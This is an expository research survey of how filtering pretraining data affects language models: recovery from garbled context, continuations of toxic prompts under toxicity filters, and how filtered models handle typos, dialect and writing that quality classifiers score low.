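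He et al. report a sample that seems to show this. They gave their Wikipedia model 120 words drawn at random from its vocabulary, ending in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person". The model continued with "New Canterbury City" and then a news item about a party vice president who had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". The output reads roughly like Wikipedia and reuses one word from the prompt, "Canterbury".

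Post-training can change the default. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the answers it was trained to give to such questions during fine-tuning. If those answers were "I don't know", the model is more likely to say "I don't know" to new unfamiliar questions. The default may therefore be the typical response to unfamiliar inputs in training, which can differ a good deal from the average of all training text.

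### Recovering as clean text accumulates

Tianxing He and colleagues tested a common worry about language models called exposure bias. A model trains on text written by people but generates by continuing its own output, so small errors might accumulate until the text becomes incoherent. They found little sign of this. Text that followed a human-written passage scored only about 1% better than text that followed the model's own output, and the difference did not grow with length.

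He and colleagues then damaged the preceding text and scored the next 20 words by their overlap with phrases in real articles. The continuation scored about 6% worse after 20 shuffled words than after an intact passage, and about 10% worse after 60. Replacing a random 30% of the words had a similar effect. They then let the model generate some text after the shuffled passage before they started scoring, and found that the loss shrank as this gap grew, which they call self-recovery.

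The phrase-overlap score doesn't measure whether the continuation is relevant to the passage before it, as they acknowledge. The model may have returned to good Wikipedia prose about the wrong person. In that case, recovery is just a slower form of reversion. Pasting clean text by someone else into the gap would test the mechanism directly. If clean context is what helps, the pasted text should work about as well as the model's own.

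The result seems to conflict with the studies in which errors led to more errors. One likely reason for the difference is that a series of wrong answers contains a pattern to continue, while shuffled words do not. If so, scattered typos should disappear from a continuation fairly quickly, but a consistent texting style ("u" for "you" every time) or steady abuse should persist. A model's own output can help it recover only if that output is clean, and a strong tendency to copy may keep it from being clean.

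### Correcting an error

A stricter form of recovery is noticing and correcting an error in the text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether a model can do this if its training text contains no errors. They pretrained models on computer-generated school maths problems with perfect step-by-step solutions. At test time, the models' usual mistake was to start calculating a quantity whose inputs were not yet known, and they could not delete the quantity once they had named it.

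The models trained on error-free text contained a good deal of information about their mistakes. With a small amount of extra training, a probe given the network's internal state predicted with 99% accuracy whether a named quantity was ready to calculate. It was right about 60% of the time on the model's own first mistakes. But when software used the probe to send the model back to the end of the previous sentence for another try, accuracy on some of the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

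Adding errors to the pretraining text worked much better. At the start of each solution step, Ye and colleagues inserted a wrong quantity with some fixed probability, followed by a marker that meant "go back", and then the right quantity. At a probability of 50%, accuracy on the same kind of problem reached 94%, although the models trained on the same number of tokens and therefore on fewer problems. The models still made few mistakes, even without loss masking on the inserted errors. With errors inserted at a rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely next step.

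The skill was hard to add after pretraining. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights, did not give the error-free models the same ability, even with plenty of examples. Full fine-tuning did, but it took resources comparable to pretraining on such data.

Ordinary web text seems to contain enough corrections for models to learn to correct errors. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) planted errors in written-out reasoning and tested models at different stages of pretraining. The ability to correct them appeared early and improved steadily, and a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens showed it on all six tasks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) ran a similar test, in which models had to continue from a corrupted step in reasoning that had originally led to the right answer. In 45% of cases they reached the right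 answer without mentioning the error, in 27% they corrected it, and in 28% they ended up wrong. A language model judged these outcomes, but a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong outcomes at 43%.

More examples of correction do not always help. *First Try Matters* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on solutions by Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, and varying the share of solutions that revise a wrong answer to a right one. A larger share did not make the models any better at correcting their wrong answers. Because the solutions came from a model that could already revise its answers, the experiment provides little evidence about a model that has never encountered a correction.

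The maths results suggest that pretraining filters should take account of pages that start badly and improve. A forum thread with a garbled question and a clear answer resembles Ye and colleagues' training data because it contains both bad text and a recovery from it. A filter that rejects any page with a garbled opening removes the examples from which a model could learn how to continue after garbled text.

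### Breaking down

There is less evidence for breakdown, and most of it is indirect. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on simple stories generated by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The model processed text letter by letter, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. They examined the model's internal states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each state down into a few active "features". When they put one typo into every word of a story, the number of distinct features active in the sixth layer rose by nearly 30%.

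Suresh and colleagues regard the extra features as spurious concepts that could distract the model. But the autoencoder had trained only on clean stories, so it had no feature for a typo and may instead have needed several unrelated ones to describe the same state. Either way, the result fits poorly with the simplest account of reversion, in which the signal from an unfamiliar input just fades. The two measurements are compatible, since a weaker state can still need more features to describe it. But this experiment measured only internal states, so it doesn't show whether the model's stories got worse.

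Loops could arise from copying. Induction heads are good at repeating whole sequences, and each repetition adds another example of the pattern to the context. If the prompt gives the network little other information to use, it may keep repeating. Blocklists create another risk. If a listed word has its own token and the filter catches every occurrence, the network never trains on that token as input, so its internal representation of the word stays close to its random starting value. The network's output after that word could be almost anything. The incoherent answers that some models give about subjects removed from their training may be another case of breakdown.

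### Telling reversion from steering back

Reversion is easy to mistake for the steering back that the formula predicts. In the earlier example with the strict filter, an ideal model continued an insult with abuse 5.5% of the time. If 0.1% of all accepted text is abusive, a network that ignored the insult and produced typical accepted text would be abusive 0.1% of the time. It would score as less toxic than the ideal model, although it had learned nothing about which continuations of an insult the filter accepts. Given a misspelled question about a deposit, the same network would produce a well-written paragraph on some other subject.

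A quick first check is to show a judge one continuation and ten possible prompts and ask which prompt produced it. If the model has fully reverted, the judge will be right about one time in ten. A better score shows that the prompt affects the continuation, but the model might only have copied a few words from it.

A stronger test could use the method of Patil and colleagues, who compared models that were identical except for their training text. It would use two lists of similar insults, A and B, and three training corpora built from the same raw text. All three corpora leave out every document that contains an insult from list B, so h is zero for those insults. They differ only in which documents with list A insults they keep. The first keeps only documents in which an apology follows the insult, the second only documents in which the insult is a quotation, and the third a random sample.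 All three keep the same number of these documents. If documents with list A insults make up one in a thousand, typical text is practically the same in all three corpora.

Then prompt the three models with insults from list B, which none of them has trained on.

| If the network | Apologies kept | Quotations kept | Random sample kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalises from the filtered examples | Apologies | Quotations | Mostly abuse |
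| Reverts to typical text | Unrelated clean text | The same | The same |
| Copies the prompt | More of the same insults | The same | The same |
| Breaks down | Loops or irrelevance | The same | The same |

A difference between the first two models could not come from reversion, because their typical text is the same. It would show that the network had learned what tends to follow an insult in accepted documents and applied it to insults it had never trained on. Scoring the output at several distances from the prompt would also reveal any gradual recovery. Real models will probably show a mixture, and the size of the difference would indicate how much of the cleaner output comes from steering back. Each corpus would need several training runs from different random starting points to rule out differences due to chance.

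## Do models trained on filtered text continue toxic prompts with toxic text?

Models trained on filtered text do continue toxic prompts with toxic text, but less often than models trained on unfiltered text. In a 2021 comparison, a strict toxicity filter on the training documents cut the rate of toxic continuations after a toxic prompt to roughly a quarter. The filtered model still produced toxic text far more often after a toxic prompt than after a harmless one, so it had not simply reverted to typical training text. It is harder to tell whether the rate fell because the model steers back to harmless text after a toxic prompt or because it produces less toxic text in general, largely regardless of the prompt.

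### How the benchmark works

Most of this evidence comes from a benchmark that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) published in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored the toxicity of sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Because toxic sentences are rare in ordinary text, they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. The scores come from Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites. Prompts that score 0.5 or more count as toxic, which gives about 22,000 toxic prompts and 77,000 non-toxic ones.

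For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. The main measure is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. This share can be high even when most continuations aren't toxic. If each one had an 8% chance of being toxic, about 88% of prompts would produce at least one.

The five models that Gehman and colleagues tested scored between 82% and 90% on toxic prompts and between 44% and 60% on non-toxic ones. CTRL-Wiki had the lowest scores. According to the paper's set-up section, it is an ordinary web-trained model with a control token for Wikipedia text placed before the prompt, although the paper elsewhere describes it as trained on just Wikipedia. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about filtering. They do suggest that a label for clean text does little to offset a toxic prompt, since the same model scored 82% on toxic prompts with the Wikipedia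 label and 85% with a label for web text.

### Four models trained on C4

Welbl and colleagues used the benchmark to compare four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. One was trained on all of C4, and the others were each trained on one of the three toxicity-filtered versions mentioned earlier. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, with a rough toxicity rate per continuation in brackets.

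| Cutoff for training documents | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% (7.8%) | 44% (2.3%) | 16% (0.70%) |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% (3.9%) | 28% (1.3%) | 9% (0.38%) |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% (3.2%) | 20% (0.89%) | 11% (0.47%) |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% (2.1%) | 17% (0.74%) | 4% (0.16%) |

The rates in brackets are arithmetic, not measurements. They treat all prompts in a class alike. If every prompt had the same chance p of a toxic continuation, the share of prompts with at least one in 25 would be

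P = 1 − (1 − p)^25, so p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/25).

By this calculation, the strictest filter made toxic continuations 3.8 times rarer after toxic prompts, 3.1 times after non-toxic prompts and 4.3 times without a prompt.

Real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic text, and this matters most when the score is near its maximum. Suppose half of the toxic prompts led to toxic text 30% of the time and the other half about 5% of the time. The standard model would still score 87%, but its average rate would be nearly 18% instead of 8%. The true rate after toxic prompts therefore probably fell by more than a factor of 3.8. Small differences in the table also mean little. For example, without a prompt, the model with a cutoff of 0.1 scored slightly worse than the one with the looser cutoff of 0.2.

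The bottom row is evidence against full reversion to typical training text, which would make toxic text equally common with and without a prompt. The most strictly filtered model produced toxic text about 13 times as often after a toxic prompt as with no prompt, compared with about 11 times for the unfiltered model. Human raters also judged whether continuations matched their prompts in topic and style, and the strictest filter lowered the average rating only from 0.92 to 0.90. Toxic prompts made up a quarter of the rated samples, so if they accounted for the whole difference, their own average would have fallen by 0.08.

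An ideal learner, fitted perfectly to the filtered data, would assign zero probability to any document scoring above the cutoff, so its loss on that document would be infinite. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, the most strictly filtered model had a loss of 3.52 per token, compared with 2.62 for the standard model. On the least toxic documents, the loss rose only from 2.30 to 2.47. Filtering made the model much worse at predicting toxic text, but the model still assigned that text some probability.

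Some of that increase could be due to general weakness, because this model trained on fewer than a quarter of the documents. Welbl and colleagues also trained a 417-million-parameter model on all of C4. Its overall loss was about the same as that of the most strictly filtered model, and its loss on toxic documents was 2.91. General weakness therefore explains about a third of the increase from 2.62 to 3.52, and the missing toxic text presumably explains the rest.

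### Steering back or a uniform drop

A uniform drop would divide the rate of toxic continuations by the same number after every prompt. Falls of 3.8, 3.1 and 4.3 times are fairly close to that pattern, but they are also compatible with the formula for an ideal learner. Under the formula, a toxic continuation becomes rarer by a factor of

h(prompt) / h(prompt + toxic continuation).

In an invented example, a harmless prompt has an acceptance probability of 0.25, which falls to 0.08 if the text turns toxic, a ratio of 3.1. A toxic prompt starts at 0.08 and falls to 0.021 after more toxic text, a ratio of 3.8. Filtering has almost the same proportional effect in both cases, even though the two prompts have very different acceptance probabilities. Averages over large classes of prompts therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

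Estimates for individual prompts could distinguish steering back from a uniform drop in toxicity. Running the filter on the unfiltered model's continuations, as described earlier, gives both values of h for each prompt, and the formula uses them to predict how far toxicity will fall. If the filtered model's toxicity fell most on the prompts with the largest predicted falls, that would be evidence of steering back, because a uniform drop would be unrelated to the predictions.

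Continuations of 20 tokens are also too short to answer this question. The earlier example of a limit on average toxicity showed that even an ideal model may produce another abusive sentence before changing its tone, and the benchmark would measure only the abusive text.

Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100 tokens and removed any incomplete sentence at the end. The same calculation gives much larger decreases under the strictest filter.

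| Length of continuation | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens | 3.8 times | 3.1 times | 4.3 times |
| Up to 100 tokens | 6.9 times | About 11 times | Over 20 times |

The order of the first two columns has reversed, so the short test can't reliably show even which prompts benefit most. On toxic prompts, the standard model scored almost the same at both lengths (87% and 86%), while the most strictly filtered model fell from 41% to 24%. Its later text may have been cleaner and lowered the score for the whole passage, as one would expect from gradual recovery or delayed steering. But the longer test also removed a known source of error. Cutting text off after exactly 20 tokens can split a harmless word and leave a rude one at the end. Such errors would make up a larger share of the filtered model's toxic scores, because it has fewer of them. Scoring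 tokens 1–20, 21–40 and so on separately would show whether the text becomes cleaner further from the prompt.

A few samples show what replaced the toxic text. After "But by the time it comes to that, the 99% will be", the standard model predicted that they would be out and would be "the losers", a continuation that scored 0.71. The most strictly filtered model wrote that they would be able to get the Apple Watch as well, then discussed Apple's developer conference. Its continuation fit the prompt's grammar but changed the subject from politics to consumer electronics. Welbl and colleagues chose these samples as illustrations, so they can't show how common such changes of subject are.

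Gehman and colleagues found some indirect support for the idea that toxic text persists through quotation. They examined 1,225 prompts for which each of their five models had produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but the harmless ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". None of the five models had trained on toxicity-filtered text, so it is still unclear whether filtering makes toxic output more likely to arise through quotation.

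### Human ratings

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API for both the filter and the benchmark because it most closely matched the target of the automatic test. The filtered models could therefore have learned to avoid any text that gets a high toxicity score, including harmless text.

To check this, they had raters judge 300 samples from each model, with at least three ratings per sample, on whether the continuation added to the toxicity of the prompt. Average human scores mostly fell along with the automatic ones, so the filters did reduce toxicity as people perceive it. In a smaller test with tweets as prompts, the average human score fell from about 0.1 to between 0.02 and 0.04 under the strictest filter, with standard errors of up to 0.04.

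Human and automatic scores agreed much less on individual samples. Across all rated samples, their rank correlation was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one. Among continuations of toxic prompts that scored above 0.75, the correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.13. With the strongest measures in place, including a second filter on the output, most continuations that scored this high were false alarms. For example, a description of a Belgian-style ale with a hint of spiciness scored 0.90.

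Many false alarms involve words for groups of people. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's continuations with scores above 0.5, and in 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear.

False alarms become a larger share of the total as real toxicity becomes rarer, which means that the automatic scores probably understate the effect of filtering. They also distort comparisons between prompts. Suppose that Perspective API wrongly flags one clean continuation in 400 after a prompt of either kind. Subtracting 0.25 percentage points from the rates in the first table changes both the 3.8 and the 3.1 to 4.1, and the difference between toxic and non-toxic prompts disappears. (Without a prompt the error rate would have to be lower, because the classifier flagged only 0.16% of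 the filtered model's continuations.)

The human ratings also have problems. Agreement between raters was only fair, and the instructions left it unclear whether quoting toxic text, either neutrally or to disagree with it, counted as toxic. The raters therefore had no fixed rule for quotations, which are one of the most informative cases because an ideal model of filtered text would often treat an insult as a quotation.

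### A replication from 2025

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on more recent architectures. They trained three sizes of Pythia and one Llama-3.2 model from scratch on a billion tokens of web text, with and without examples that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25. For the one-billion-parameter Pythia, filtering lowered the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 85% to 51% for toxic prompts and from 34% to 20% for non-toxic ones. The same calculation as before gives 2.6-fold and 1.8-fold reductions.

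They replaced the filtered examples with clean text so that both models trained on the same amount, which removes one of the doubts about the earlier study. The filtered model predicted clean web text about as well as the unfiltered one, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 18.6 against 18.7. The drop in toxicity therefore can't result from the filtered model being weaker.

In all four models, the fall was larger after toxic prompts (2.5 to 2.8 times) than after non-toxic ones (1.8 to 2.0 times). Welbl and colleagues also found a larger fall after toxic prompts in their short test. This pattern is consistent with models steering back most strongly after the worst prompts, but for the billion-parameter Pythia, an error rate of one in 200 clean continuations would again be enough to explain the difference.

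Detoxify both filtered the training text and scored the output, so Coalson and colleagues ran a second classifier, which detects stereotypes and other indirect forms of toxicity, on the same model's continuations. Its figures fell from 78% to 54% for toxic prompts and from 35% to 28% for non-toxic ones. Measured per continuation, they fell by factors of 1.9 and 1.3. The effect is smaller with this classifier, which played no part in the filtering, but the classifier also looks for subtler toxicity that the filter was less likely to remove.

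*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) added text from 4chan, an abusive web forum, to C4 instead of filtering toxic text out. The base model became more toxic the more 4chan text it was trained on.

### Larger models follow the prompt more closely

Several developers have measured how the toxicity of a continuation depends on the toxicity of the prompt, but they did not compare filtered and unfiltered training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) covers the Gopher family, which ranges from 44 million to 280 billion parameters. Toxic prompts generally led to more toxic continuations, and this effect grew with model size up to about 7 billion parameters. Without a prompt, toxicity was low and did not increase with model size.

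*GLaM* (2021) reports that the toxicity of a 1.2-trillion-parameter model's continuations closely followed the toxicity of its prompts. The web pages in the model's training data had passed a quality filter that kept about 2% of the raw tokens, so a strict quality filter evidently does not stop a model from continuing a toxic prompt with toxic text. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that continuations also became more toxic as prompts did, both for its own model and for GPT-3.

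The second halves of the original sentences are a poor guide to how people would respond to a toxic prompt. Gehman and colleagues selected whole sentences by their toxicity and then split them, and the toxic words usually fall in only one half. This partly explains why the second half is slightly less toxic when the first half is more toxic. Comparing the models with these sentences makes them look unusually prone to imitating their prompts.

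Gopher's continuations were nearly always less toxic than the prompts. This could happen without a filter, because prompts selected for high toxicity are extreme cases, and text that follows an extreme case tends to be closer to average even in a raw corpus. Isolating the filter's effect requires a comparison with a model trained on the raw corpus.

A model can follow a toxic prompt and still steer back toward milder text. In the earlier example of an insult, the ideal filtered model was far less abusive than the raw corpus but still far more abusive than typical accepted text. Coalson and colleagues' figures show both effects. On toxic prompts, the unfiltered Pythia models scored 80%, 82% and 85% in order of size, from 160 million to a billion parameters, and the filtered ones scored 43%, 47% and 51%. Filtering lowered the scores, but they still rose with model size.

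This may also explain a puzzle in the older results. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 0.6% in C4. By the same calculation as before, Welbl and colleagues' standard model produced toxic text less than half as often as GPT-2 when there was no prompt, but almost equally often after a toxic prompt. It had more than ten times as many parameters as the GPT-2 version compared, so a stronger tendency to follow the prompt could have cancelled out the benefit of cleaner training text.

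A polite context can weaken the tendency of larger models to respond to toxic prompts with more toxic text. The Gopher researchers placed a description of a respectful, polite and inclusive assistant before a conversation and then tested toxic questions. Toxicity no longer increased with model size, and in most cases it fell slightly as models grew from 117 million parameters. Larger models may also have followed the polite description more closely. Even with this description, an automated search for harmful prompts found some that led the model to insult the user.

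### Other filters and later training

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, filtered out hostile viewpoints rather than rude language. They wrote short "trigger phrases", such as a claim that illegal immigrants are taking the jobs of working-class citizens, and appended each one to the opening of every document. A language model trained on unfiltered text then calculated how likely each phrase was to follow that opening. A high probability suggests that the document expresses similar views, so they discarded documents that scored above a cutoff. This removed 3.7% of the text left after filtering with a word blocklist.

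The models had 355 million parameters, and each was scored for "maximum toxicity" on 5,000 continuations. The score was 0.93 with unfiltered text, 0.88 with the blocklist alone and 0.78 with both filters. These scores are not comparable with the percentages in the first table, and they combine all prompts, so they can't show whether filtering reduced toxicity more for toxic prompts than for others. Filtering with one trigger phrase gave 0.75, lower than filtering with all the phrases together, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

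The filter was not very precise. Eleven of the researchers' colleagues labelled samples and found that 83% of the documents marked for removal were harmless, 9.4% were harmful and 5.9% explained or opposed harmful views. Of the documents to be kept, 0.66% were harmful and 0.80% explained or opposed harmful views. If these rates hold at the final cutoff, the filter removed only about a third of the harmful documents, along with about a fifth of those that explained or opposed such views. An ideal model would draw on these explanations and rebuttals to continue a bigoted prompt with criticism or context, so removing them weakens the model's ability to respond this way.

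Much of the reduction is possible even when a model trains on filtered text only at the end. Ngo and colleagues trained the model that had used only a blocklist for another 30,000 steps on the fully filtered text. Its maximum toxicity was then 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on that text for all 360,000 steps. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web documents, and its score on toxic prompts fell from 88% to 59%.

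Deleting toxic text gives a model no direct evidence about what should not follow an insult. Coalson and colleagues' own method provides this evidence by keeping the text and penalising the model for predicting the 2% of tokens that contribute most to toxic output. This lowered the billion-parameter Pythia's toxicity on toxic prompts to 10%, compared with 51% for filtering, though its perplexity on clean text rose from 18.7 to 22.2. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) tests a method that includes loss masking, a milder option.

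*Deep Ignorance* (2025) raises the question of why filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity. Part of the reason is probably that a model can continue a toxic prompt by copying its vocabulary and tone, whereas a question about a removed subject does not usually contain the facts needed to answer it.

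## How well do filtered models handle typos, poor writing and dialect?

When developers tighten a quality filter, their models get worse at predicting the kind of text the filter removes, but benchmark scores usually rise. Benchmark questions are cleanly written, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles a question full of typos. The evidence of harm is stronger for dialect and for text about minority groups, because toxicity filters often remove such text even when it is harmless.

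### Predicting, understanding and imitating

A model can handle a prompt like "how do i get my depsoit back from landlrod" badly in several ways. It can give the misspelled words a very low probability, which raises its loss. It can misinterpret the question, which lowers its accuracy on tasks. It can also interpret the question correctly but answer in the same careless style.

A model can have a high loss on a prompt and still answer it well. Suppose a filter keeps 20% of all documents but only 2% of those that open with a misspelled question. An ideal learner trained on the filtered data gives such an opening a tenth of its probability in the unfiltered data, which adds about 0.15 nats per token to the loss on a 15-token prompt. But the user supplies the prompt, and filtering changes the learner's predictions after it only if the filter's decision on documents with that opening depends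 on the text that follows.

The loss on a document of n tokens combines both parts:

loss = −(1/n) × [log P(opening) + log P(rest | opening)].

Only the second term concerns the answer, so a high loss averaged over whole documents can show that a model predicts messy text badly, but not that it misunderstands it.

### Higher benchmark scores, worse prediction

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web crawl. Each selection was large enough that no model had to train on the same text twice, so a shortage of text can't explain the results. With four of the five trusted sets they tried for the classifier, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, generally improved as the selection became stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dropped at the strictest settings,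 probably because the selected pages were too specialised.

The models mostly did not become better at predicting the trusted set, as they should have if the classifier selected pages that resemble it. As the selection tightened, the loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose, except when the trusted set was ARC-Easy. In two cases, strict selection gave a higher loss than no selection.

KnowledgePile, one of the trusted sets, was divided into tenths by classifier score. As data selection became stricter, the model's loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring tenth but rose sharply on the lowest-scoring tenth. The classifier penalises resemblance to the average web page, so it gives low scores even to some documents in the trusted set. Strict selection removes the web pages most like those documents, leaving the model fewer relevant examples to learn from.

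Even the lowest tenth of a curated collection is probably competent prose, so this experiment doesn't measure how well the models predict misspelled or rambling text, where the increase may well be larger. The accuracy gains were measured on ARC-Easy, whose questions are carefully edited. A filtered model could answer those questions better than an unfiltered one and still do worse when a hurried user types them.

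Welbl and colleagues found that their strictest toxicity filter lowered accuracy from 50.1% to 34.9% on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from its wider context. Their 417-million-parameter model got 41.9% right, although its overall loss was about the same as the filtered model's. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, and the filter may have removed a lot of similar text because it contained quarrels and swearing. Two models with similar average losses can therefore differ considerably on a task that depends on one kind of text.

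### Does clean training text help with dirty text?

A filter could still benefit people who write badly if training on clean text made a model better at dirty text too. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this idea into a test of whether a filter's ranking reflects quality. A clean dataset passes the test if

L(trained on clean, tested on dirty) ≤ L(trained on dirty, tested on dirty),

where L is the loss and both models train on the same number of examples. An ideal learner trained on clean text could at best draw level, so any advantage must come from imperfect training, in which a network learns faster from clean text.

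They first made dirty text artificially by shuffling the tokens of each web document with a fixed probability, so that a dataset at the 30% level contained about 30% shuffled documents. They then trained a model at each level and tested it at all the levels. In most cases, a model trained on a cleaner mixture did better on a dirtier one than a model trained on the dirtier mixture itself. The model trained without any shuffled documents did not have this advantage.

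The exception has a plausible explanation. A dirty mixture still contains intact documents, on which the cleaner model does better, and a model probably needs only a few shuffled documents to learn that their word order is meaningless. A model trained on none would keep predicting grammatical sentences and have a high loss on every shuffled page. If garbled prompts work the same way, a filter that lets a little messy text through would do much less harm than one that removes it all.

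Nait Saada and colleagues also checked whether the pattern depended on scale by fitting curves to results from models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The pattern changed little in larger models, but with longer training, cleaner text had an advantage in a narrower range of mixtures. This fits the imperfect-training explanation, since longer training should bring a network closer to the ideal.

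The test gave a different result when a quality classifier decided what counted as clean. Training on higher-scoring text did not generally improve predictions on lower-scoring text. When the crawl was divided into bands by score, models trained on average-scoring text had a lower loss on both the bottom 30% and the top 5% than models trained on those bands themselves, possibly because the middle bands contain more varied text.

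Typos are in one respect closer to the artificial case, because they damage otherwise ordinary text, whereas low-scoring web pages also differ from high-scoring ones in subject and style. Training on clean text may therefore help more with a misspelled question than with one in an unfamiliar register, although neither experiment tested this.

### What discarded text adds

Mohri and colleagues measured what models gain from text that developers usually throw away. They trained models on the raw pool of 670 million tokens described earlier and on its five filtered versions, repeating the text as many times as helped. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did worse on the raw pool than on the four more mildly filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing.

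This result depends on filtered text running out. DCLM-Baseline leaves only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens in the pool, so a model has to train on them many times. With a larger pool, it takes more computing power before unfiltered text gives better results. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection, unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs, so developers still have good reason to filter.

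They also added junk to the pool. One kind was extra web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the pool. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with the shuffled text than with the pool alone, except at the largest amount. Shuffling keeps related words such as "France" and "Paris" together in a document, which may be why the model could still learn from the shuffled text. The other kind, documents made of random letter strings, did little harm to larger models. The smallest model did worse with either kind.

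Mohri and colleagues expect false text to be more harmful than badly formed text. A model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. A misspelled but accurate forum post is unusual only in its form, so by their reasoning a large model should be able to learn from it.

But their main results come from three collections of fairly clean text: C4, a set of educational web pages and a set of synthetic articles. They show that messy training text can help a model predict clean text. They don't show whether it helps with messy prompts, although a model trained on messy text should at least predict such text better.

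In a smaller test, Mohri and colleagues compared a model trained on the pool alone with one trained on the pool plus twice as much text from shuffled documents. The model trained with shuffled documents had a lower average loss on raw Common Crawl text, but it had no advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the text is shuffled. The model apparently uses the opening of a document to predict what kind of text will follow, which should help it interpret a messy prompt but may also lead it to copy the prompt's style.

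In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the training text with random tokens. They suspected that models learn to predict corrupted tokens from earlier corrupted tokens. A short warm-up on synthetic sequences with simple patterns reduced the attention between corrupted tokens during later training and let a billion-parameter model reach the same loss with up to 49% less natural text. Like Mohri and colleagues, they mainly studied noise in training data and measured its effect on clean text, so "robustness to noise" here doesn't mean robustness to typos in a prompt.

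### Typos in the prompt

*Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) contains the most direct statement about errors in prompts. It describes phi-1, a small model for writing Python code, trained on "textbook quality" data that included synthetic text generated by GPT-3.5. The paper reports in its conclusion that performance "substantially degrades when there are grammatical mistakes in the prompt", and attributes this to the structured training data and its lack of variety in language and style.

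That explanation is plausible, but the conclusion gives no figure for the drop. It also compares phi-1 with larger coding models, and small models may be more fragile whatever their training data. The synthetic text is another complication. Language models make far fewer grammatical mistakes than people do, so phi-1's training text was probably more uniform than a quality-filtered web crawl.

The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which covers a later model from the same series, warns that the model performs worse on less common varieties of English than on standard American English, and describes this as a limitation of the base model. This report also doesn't compare the model with a version trained on differently filtered text.

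None of these works tests misspelled prompts on models that differ only in their pretraining filter. Such a test could use models like those of Nait Saada and colleagues, which differ only in how strictly the developer selected their text. The experimenter would add typos to ARC-Easy's questions at several rates and measure how much accuracy each model loses.

A model that loses more accuracy to typos can still be the better choice for a user who makes them. For example, if typos lower a filtered model's accuracy from 60% to 54% and an unfiltered model's from 52% to 49%, the filtered model loses twice as many points but is still more accurate. A separate comparison of the spelling in the two models' written answers would show whether either one copies the errors.

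The difference may well be small for typical web filters, because the heuristics described earlier do not count spelling mistakes and DCLM's trusted set includes questions from Reddit, which presumably contain some typos. Many common misspellings should therefore survive even strict filtering. Rare ones are harder for a model because they break a word into an unusual series of tokens that may never have appeared in its training data. A model would train on far fewer misspellings of either kind if its filter selected only edited prose or its corpus were mostly synthetic text.

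### Whose writing gets a high quality score

A quality filter can also reject text that has nothing wrong with it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description. The filter is a classifier that separates Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. The articles all belong to one genre, and each newspaper can be matched to public data about the area around its school.

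Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. Each effect was modest when the others were held constant. A one-point rise in a school's average score was associated with either a doubling of local home values or a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree. A school in an entirely rural county would score about 7 points lower than one in an entirely urban county. Together, the factors in the analysis explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

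Subject and form made a larger difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. A first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. User prompts are usually short and full of "I" and "you", so this filter would give them lower scores for reasons unrelated to how well they are written.

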